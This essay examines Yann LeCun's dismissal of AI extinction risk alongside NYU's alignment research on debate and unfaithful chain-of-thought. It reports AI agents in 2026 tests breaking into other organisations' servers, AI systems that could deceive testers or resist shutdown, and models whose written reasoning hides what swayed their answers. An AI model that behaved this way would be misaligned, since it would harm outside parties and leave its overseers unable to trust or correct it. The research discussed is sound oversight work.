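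LeCun's statements also conflict on whether people could repair a bad guardrail. In 2019 he said machines would be easier to control than people because engineers could change their intrinsic objectives directly. By 2022 he wanted to block outside changes to the intrinsic cost so that the machine would not drift towards bad behaviour. Perhaps he meant that only the manufacturer could change it, between versions. That would be workable, but the manufacturer would have to get the machine back to make the change.

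A fair reply is that LeCun was describing a research direction and that every part of it was sketchy. His 2023 slides did list learning the cost modules as unsolved. Byrnes anticipated this reply and rejected it. He argued that if someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species, the question of whether it would care about people could not be put off along with the other technical details. Byrnes has the stronger argument, because LeCun has usefully shown where safe goals would go in a machine but has not shown how to write them.

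### What language models lack

LeCun's case against LLMs is independent of his own design, and part of it is mathematical. In the 2023 talk he supposed that each token has a probability $e$ of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$
P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n .
$$

With an error rate of $e = 0.01$ per token, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 tokens has about a 0.004% chance. LeCun concluded that such models were "doomed" and could not be controlled without a major redesign. The formula assumes the error rate stays constant and a model can never recover from a mistake. A model that notices an error and tries again breaks the second assumption.

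LeCun took a more careful position in a later conversation with Google's James Manyika, published in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He said that LLMs lack a world model and do not search for answers. He acknowledged that some systems generate many candidate answers and select the best, but called this a very primitive kind of search and said such systems were "no longer pure LLMs". He also noted that a computer can check programs and mathematical proofs automatically, which makes it easier to train a model to produce them.

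박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun told an audience in Seoul on October 12, 2026, that current AI only reproduces knowledge humanity has already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He said AI taking over the world was science fiction because current systems are not clever enough to control people.

The exception was necessary because AI systems had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. It is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's 2023 formula, which implies that long correct answers are very unlikely. A new proof or a large working program can need a long chain of correct steps, and such chains are evidently possible whatever the error rate per token.

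LeCun can still say that these systems succeed where answers are easy to check and that they understand the physical world poorly, since success in mathematics does not contradict either claim. But an argument about safety cannot easily exempt software, because an AI system that escapes its developers' control would probably do so by writing and running code, which does not require knowing how to do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

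LeCun does not think the limits are permanent either. He told Manyika there was "no question" that machines would one day match human intelligence in every domain, though he expected people to remain in charge of them. His argument about LLMs is therefore mainly about when machines will reach that level and which design will get them there. If he is right, there is more time to work on alignment, but the work may still be necessary.

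### Gradual progress and the comparison with jets

In Seoul, LeCun also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. He argued that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so no system could suddenly acquire superhuman powers and rule over people. He had also made the comparison with jets in 2019, when he admitted there would be mistakes and recalled that early jetliners lost wings.

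Engineers made jets very safe without having a complete theory of safety in advance. They could do so because each crash was limited, left wreckage to study, and gave them a chance to redesign the aircraft. The comparison holds for AI failures of that kind, but not for irreversible ones, which are the only kind at issue in a dispute about extinction.

A jet also cannot behave well only during inspections, and that kind of deception is close to the centre of Bengio's concern. Goldman (2026) reported that Bengio had warned for several years about superintelligent systems because of their potential for self-preservation and deception. A system that deceived its testers would undermine trial and error, since its developers would learn the wrong lesson from each trial. Bengio told Goldman in January 2026 that new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". *AI godfather warns humanity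 risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that he was still warning in May that machines with their own "preservation goals" could threaten humanity within ten years. The two statements are compatible, because even if a solution exists, companies racing each other may not use it in time.

### The 2026 incidents and the Fortune interview

Several AI companies had safety failures in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic said three of its models had hacked into three organisations during tests, and in early August Meta reported a similar case. ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. In September,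 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns" about the rogue-agent incidents and was not worried "at all" about extinction, so the headline slightly misplaces the quotation. He said the agents had done exactly what people asked them to, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI labs did not understand cybersecurity.

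LeCun may well be right about the cause of the break-ins. Better isolation would probably have stopped them, and nothing in the public accounts shows a model trying to preserve itself or gain power for its own sake, so the incidents are weak evidence that AI poses an extinction risk.

Yet LeCun's diagnosis is hard to reconcile with his earlier reassurance. In 2019 he said people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a powerful machine without safeguards, and in 2023 he relied on sandbox testing to solve alignment. By his own account, leading companies then built bad sandboxes. If the agents were doing as asked when they broke into other companies' computers, they also fit Russell's description of a machine that pursues its assigned goal by means nobody wanted. The incidents therefore weaken LeCun's claim that competent people will take the obvious precautions, though they have little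 bearing on his claim about motives.

In the same interview, LeCun said that many people who work on AI safety have an agenda, and explained that he meant effective altruism (EA), a philosophical movement whose members have often made AI risk a priority. He called EA "super toxic" and a "complete disaster", and said its followers in AI labs suffered from paranoia that led to bad decisions. He called Amodei "deluded" and said Amodei was committed to Open Philanthropy, an EA-aligned funder now called Coefficient Giving. Amodei has denied being an EA adherent, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views.

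Forlini added that, according to the Financial Times, some staff at AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling over fears that their work could do serious harm. This supports LeCun's observation that people are distressed, but it does not show whether they are mistaken. The remarks about EA do not answer Russell, because the problem he illustrates with the coffee robot does not depend on who describes it.

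### Did Meta's interests shape these views?

A company that sells AI has a reason to want the public and lawmakers to be calm about it, and for years LeCun was one of Meta's most senior scientists. In June 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quoted him calling the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". He has not softened such statements since leaving Meta at the end of 2025, which suggests that his salary was not their main cause. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (May 2026), he described extinction fears as wrong and "extremely destructive", partly because they were making some teenagers depressed, and he was no milder in the October interviews.

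The MIT talk of July 2023 is a finer test because it directly touched on Meta's business. LeCun promoted Llama 2, Meta's new freely available model, and argued that the models beneath everyone's AI assistants had to be open because control by a few companies was too dangerous. That argument suited Meta's strategy well. But in the same talk he said that LLMs, the kind of model he had just promoted, were doomed. An executive merely repeating the company's line would probably not have said that. Meta's interests may have affected which opinions he emphasized most, particularly on openness, but they do not explain all of them.

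LeCun still has a financial interest in the debate after leaving Meta. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), his company, AMI Labs, raised a reported $1 billion to build world models as an alternative to LLMs. His claim that LLMs cannot reach real intelligence is now also a reason to invest in the company, and his claim that objective-driven systems are controllable would help to sell them. He published his design for such systems more than three years before he left Meta to found AMI Labs, so his belief in it predates the company, but he could now lose money by changing his mind.

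LeCun makes the same charge against AI chief executives. He said in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026) that they have a vested interest in the power of their products. Five months later he told Forlini that their talk of AI killing everyone was the worst marketing campaign imaginable. The two remarks could both be true of different warnings, but the second weakens any theory that executives talk about extinction to sell AI.

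LeCun made the 2019, 2022 and 2023 arguments under NYU's name as well as the company's. That lent academic standing to opinions that were sometimes convenient for Meta, though he was speaking for himself and not for CDS. He also described people in AI safety so broadly that an alignment researcher at the centre could reasonably have felt included.

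## What the alignment studies at CDS show, and whether LeCun's views affected them

In October 2022 CILVR, the NYU lab that LeCun co-founded, announced on its news page that two of its members, Sam Bowman and He He, were starting an alignment research group. Four months earlier the lab had publicised LeCun's position paper on autonomous machines on the same page and asked for comments. Bowman and He both held faculty posts at CDS, so LeCun's lab and centre now had a research group motivated by fears he dismissed.

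### Why Bowman started the group

Bowman gave the reasons in an introductory post for NYU. He thought another decade or so of progress could plausibly produce machines with human-like language, reasoning and planning, and that these would be dangerous if they were competent enough and people could not reliably audit their reasoning. He also accepted instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with many different goals would tend to seek power and resist being switched off. LeCun had rejected that argument in his 2019 exchange with Russell.

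Another of Bowman's points bears on LeCun's faith in trial and error. Developers might train a model to be truthful and appear to succeed. A simple model would probably have learned to try to tell the truth, but one that understood its situation might have learned to say whatever its developers believed. Both would give the same answers in any test where the developers were right, so passing would not show which kind they had built.

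About a dozen researchers joined the NYU Alignment Research Group at the start, though Bowman noted that not all of them would endorse everything in the post. They planned experiments on LLMs, including tests of debate between AI systems and of how far a model's written reasoning can differ from its behaviour. Bowman described university labs as mostly labels for clusters of people within existing departments, and the group fits that description because it overlaps with CILVR, CDS, the linguistics department and a language lab called ML².

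### Who paid for it, and what happened when Bowman left

Some of the money came from Open Philanthropy, whose ties to effective altruism LeCun later held against Amodei. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists Bowman and He He among the recipients of $14.5 million in April 2022, six months before the group's launch, but gives no individual amounts. Open Philanthropy also recommended $40,000 over three years for one dataset project by Bowman, paid through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Bowman's other funders included Eric and Wendy Schmidt and the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

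In the founding post, Bowman said this was "a little, but not really" about effective altruism. He had encountered the movement through charitable giving unrelated to AI, and it had drawn his attention to some of the ideas. He thought the case for concern stood regardless of which communities had promoted it.

Bowman was already at Anthropic when he announced the group. According to an older NYU profile, his leave began in the summer of 2022, and he was still advising research at the university but not accepting new students. Bowman now describes the leave as long-term and says he led the group from 2022 to 2024. The Foresight Institute's page on him refers to his active time at NYU in the past tense.

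The group continued after he left. In July 2026 NYU (2026) announced that Microsoft had chosen the group for an alliance of outside researchers who look for weaknesses in AI systems. The selection came with an unrestricted gift of $25,000. NYU named Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren as the group's leaders. By Bowman's own dates he had already left, so He He and Ren, both assistant professors of computer science and data science, probably run it from day to day.

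Only some of the people He He supervised went to safety-minded employers. Of three doctoral graduates from 2024, Yanda Chen went to Anthropic, Trieu Trinh to Google DeepMind and Pang to Meta. Shi Feng, a postdoc whom Bowman and He He co-supervised, became an assistant professor at George Washington University.

### Can a debate help someone who cannot check the answer?

Much of the group's work concerned scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose answers its supervisors lack the knowledge to check. Developers commonly train a model by having people rate its answers. If the raters cannot tell true answers from merely convincing ones, the training rewards answers for being convincing. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed addressing this through debate, in which two equally capable systems argue opposite sides and each has an incentive to expose the other's false claims.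 The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

Two earlier studies that Bowman co-wrote had found that one or two turns of argument did not help people answer hard reading questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested longer debates, with a larger gap in knowledge between debaters and judge, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Each debate was about a hard question on a science fiction story, with two possible answers. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they chose to quote. After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

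For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. This was a deliberately harsh version of ordinary training from human ratings. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from NYU's debate team. In some sessions, GPT-4 acted as the debaters or the adviser.

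The researchers ranked judges by the score

$$
S = \log_2 p^* - 0.05\,t ,
$$

where $p^*$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. This rule rewards honesty about uncertainty. Ignoring the charge for time, a judge who is 70% sure and reports 70% can expect a score of about −0.88. Reporting 95% instead would lower it to about −1.35, because a confident mistake costs so much.

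| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| One human adviser | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| One GPT-4 adviser | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Judges were ten percentage points more accurate with human debate than with a single human adviser. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistakes judges made with an adviser, the adviser had hidden the decisive evidence and the judge had failed to draw it out. GPT-4 misled judges less often than dishonest human advisers did. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one.

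The scores are less encouraging than the accuracy figures. A judge who reported 50–50 at the start and stopped would have scored −1, and the average judge did worse than that in every setting except human debate. The main result was only just statistically significant ($p=0.04$), and the researchers did not assign sessions to settings at random. They added the single adviser and the AI debaters partway through, when the pool of participants had changed. The main result held only narrowly when they checked for differences between judges.

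Michael and colleagues suggested that debate between AI systems might start to help once the systems argued better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then reported success in training models to debate. That work had feedback from the NYU group and some of the same funders. Another gap in the NYU experiment was that its judges had no prior opinions about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) addressed this with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. Both groups judged factual claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser.

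The newest results support debate more clearly for human judges than for AI ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific developments. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. This supports the NYU team's prediction about better debaters, although 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, which could have been due to chance.

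*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a possible reason for such mixed results. The experiments used programming and logic problems in which the AI judge could see the whole question. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so at least on these problems the benefit came from one independent critique rather than from back-and-forth debate.

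David Rein, a lead author of the NYU debate study, also led the work on GPQA (2023), a set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard to answer by searching the web. They suit oversight research because a non-expert supervisor cannot easily look up who is right. Elasky and colleagues already count graduate-level science among the tasks at which both frontier and freely available models succeed. GPQA is therefore much less useful for comparing the best models, but non-expert supervisors would still struggle to check the answers.

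### Does a model's written reasoning reveal what swayed it?

Supervisors might also read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Bowman tested whether that reasoning could be trusted. They added something to each question that pushed the model towards a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion that the answer was A. They found that models gave misleading explanations, in which the suggestion changed the answer but the written reasoning gave only other grounds.

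Later researchers found related behaviour without planting a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) covered 15 frontier models and 4,834 pairs of logically opposite questions. For example, the researchers might ask a model whether one river is longer than another, then swap the rivers and ask again. One answer must be yes and the other no, but models sometimes answered no to both and changed their arguments to fit. To exclude random errors, the researchers counted a pair only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the errors matched a wider bias towards yes or no on similar questions. A reader who saw only one of the two answers might find nothing wrong with its reasoning.

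Anthropic repeated the hint test on two models built to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, and published an example in which Claude changed its answer without giving the real reason. The problem therefore persisted in newer models, though training can reduce it. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) used the suggested-answer test from the 2023 study to train a model to reason the same way with and without the suggestion. A model that ignores suggestions has fewer influences to report, but it may still not report those that remain.

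These findings partly support LeCun's argument that LLMs need a redesign. If an LLM's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why it acts, the explicit objectives in his design become more attractive. But the findings also count against his confidence that developers will notice and correct problems as they appear, since misleading explanations make problems harder to notice.

### How divided were LeCun's colleagues?

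A few months before the group's launch, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed opinion in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Most of the survey's organisers, including Bowman and Pang, were at NYU, and Michael was a postdoc at CDS by the following May (Data Skeptic, 2023). The researchers analysed answers only from the 327 respondents, out of 480, who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years.

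Among respondents who took a side, 36% agreed, at least weakly, that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. LeCun was therefore with the majority of the field, but the 36% took seriously a fear that he described as preposterous. More respondents shared his doubt that bigger versions of existing systems would be enough. Only 17% thought that scaling up established techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP, although respondents had guessed that 47% would think so.

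The wording of the catastrophe question drew many complaints. Some respondents said they would have agreed with something less extreme than nuclear war, and others objected to the idea that machines make decisions at all. The 36% who agreed that a catastrophe was plausible did not necessarily expect one. The sample covered about 5% of eligible researchers and over-represented the United States and probably Twitter users. The survey shows that the field was divided, but it does not measure the balance of opinion at NYU.

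Another result is relevant to joint university and company posts like the one LeCun held. Among respondents in universities, 82% thought private companies had too much influence on the direction of the field, compared with 58% of those in industry. The gap may mean that working for a company changes people's opinions, or that people who are comfortable with companies are more likely to join them.

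### Where alignment research and Meta met

Meta was involved in some alignment research at NYU. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records what 1,500 people born in 75 countries wanted from AI systems and how they rated 21 language models in 8,011 live conversations. Its authors include He He and Adina Williams, who gave her affiliation as "MetaAI". A Meta grant supported the project. The NSF and Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, provided additional money for human raters through NYU.

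Kirk and colleagues found no model that suited everyone. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice out of four. When only one group, such as men, chose the model, everyone else tended to get one they liked less. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, which CILVR reported as good news for He He.

PRISM is weaker evidence of a tie to FAIR than the names suggest. Researchers at Oxford led the data collection and analysis, while He He and Williams advised on the analysis. "MetaAI" could also mean a part of Meta outside FAIR. The study treats alignment mainly as a question of whose preferences a model should follow, and someone can care about that without fearing that AI will cause human extinction.

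An older paper ties FAIR to a method much like debate. *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) gave each possible answer to a reading question its own software agent, which picked sentences from the text to persuade a judge model. Rob Fergus, Jason Weston and Kyunghyun Cho listed both NYU and Facebook AI Research as affiliations on the paper. Ethan Perez, its first author, later worked with Bowman on the study of written reasoning.

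The team also tested the agents' sentences on people, using exam questions with four options. With no text, people picked the right answer 52.5% of the time. A sentence from the most persuasive agent raised this to 74.6% if the agent was defending the right answer. If it was defending a wrong one, the share choosing that answer rose from 15.8% to 31.1%. The sentences helped right answers more than wrong ones, as debate requires, but the difference between the two gains was only about seven points. The team presented the work as a way to improve question answering, not as a safety method. Still, people at FAIR could clearly work on the technical problems that alignment researchers study without sharing their fears.

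### Did LeCun help or hinder the group?

The group's founding post, funding notices and papers contain no direct evidence that LeCun did either. Bowman's post does not mention him or describe any resistance from colleagues at NYU. The funding notices do not name him, and he is not an author of any of the alignment studies. His lab, CILVR, was willing to announce the group on its news page, and it still lists language model alignment and control among its projects. But the announcement does not show that LeCun approved it or read it beforehand.

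LeCun would have had few formal ways to stop the work. He had not directed CDS since 2014, and the group had outside money and needed no new department. NYU had granted Bowman tenure in June 2022, four months before the launch, so Bowman could contradict a famous colleague without risking the job. He He, still an assistant professor in 2026, had less protection but stayed with the group.

LeCun could also have influenced students in less visible ways. Michael and colleagues warned in their survey paper that young researchers may avoid a topic they think important if they expect the field not to value it. A CDS student who heard the center's best-known professor call extinction fears ridiculous might have chosen another subject, or might have joined the alignment group to prove him wrong. Neither choice would show up much in public records, and a student's account would be better evidence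 than the location of LeCun's office.

Bowman did discuss obstacles in online comments, where he said he thought his lab was limited by things other than talent and outside support, but he didn't name them there. He also wrote that academics in general were increasingly put off by "clumsy, arrogant presentations of the basic arguments for concern", which puts at least part of the blame on people who shared his worries. The founding post does criticize serious researchers for making extreme negative claims about language models, but its example, that the models cannot handle negation, is not one of LeCun's main arguments.

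Anthropic had the clearest effect on the group of any employer. It hired Bowman, the group's founder, before the group began, and because of the leave that followed, he took no new doctoral students at NYU.
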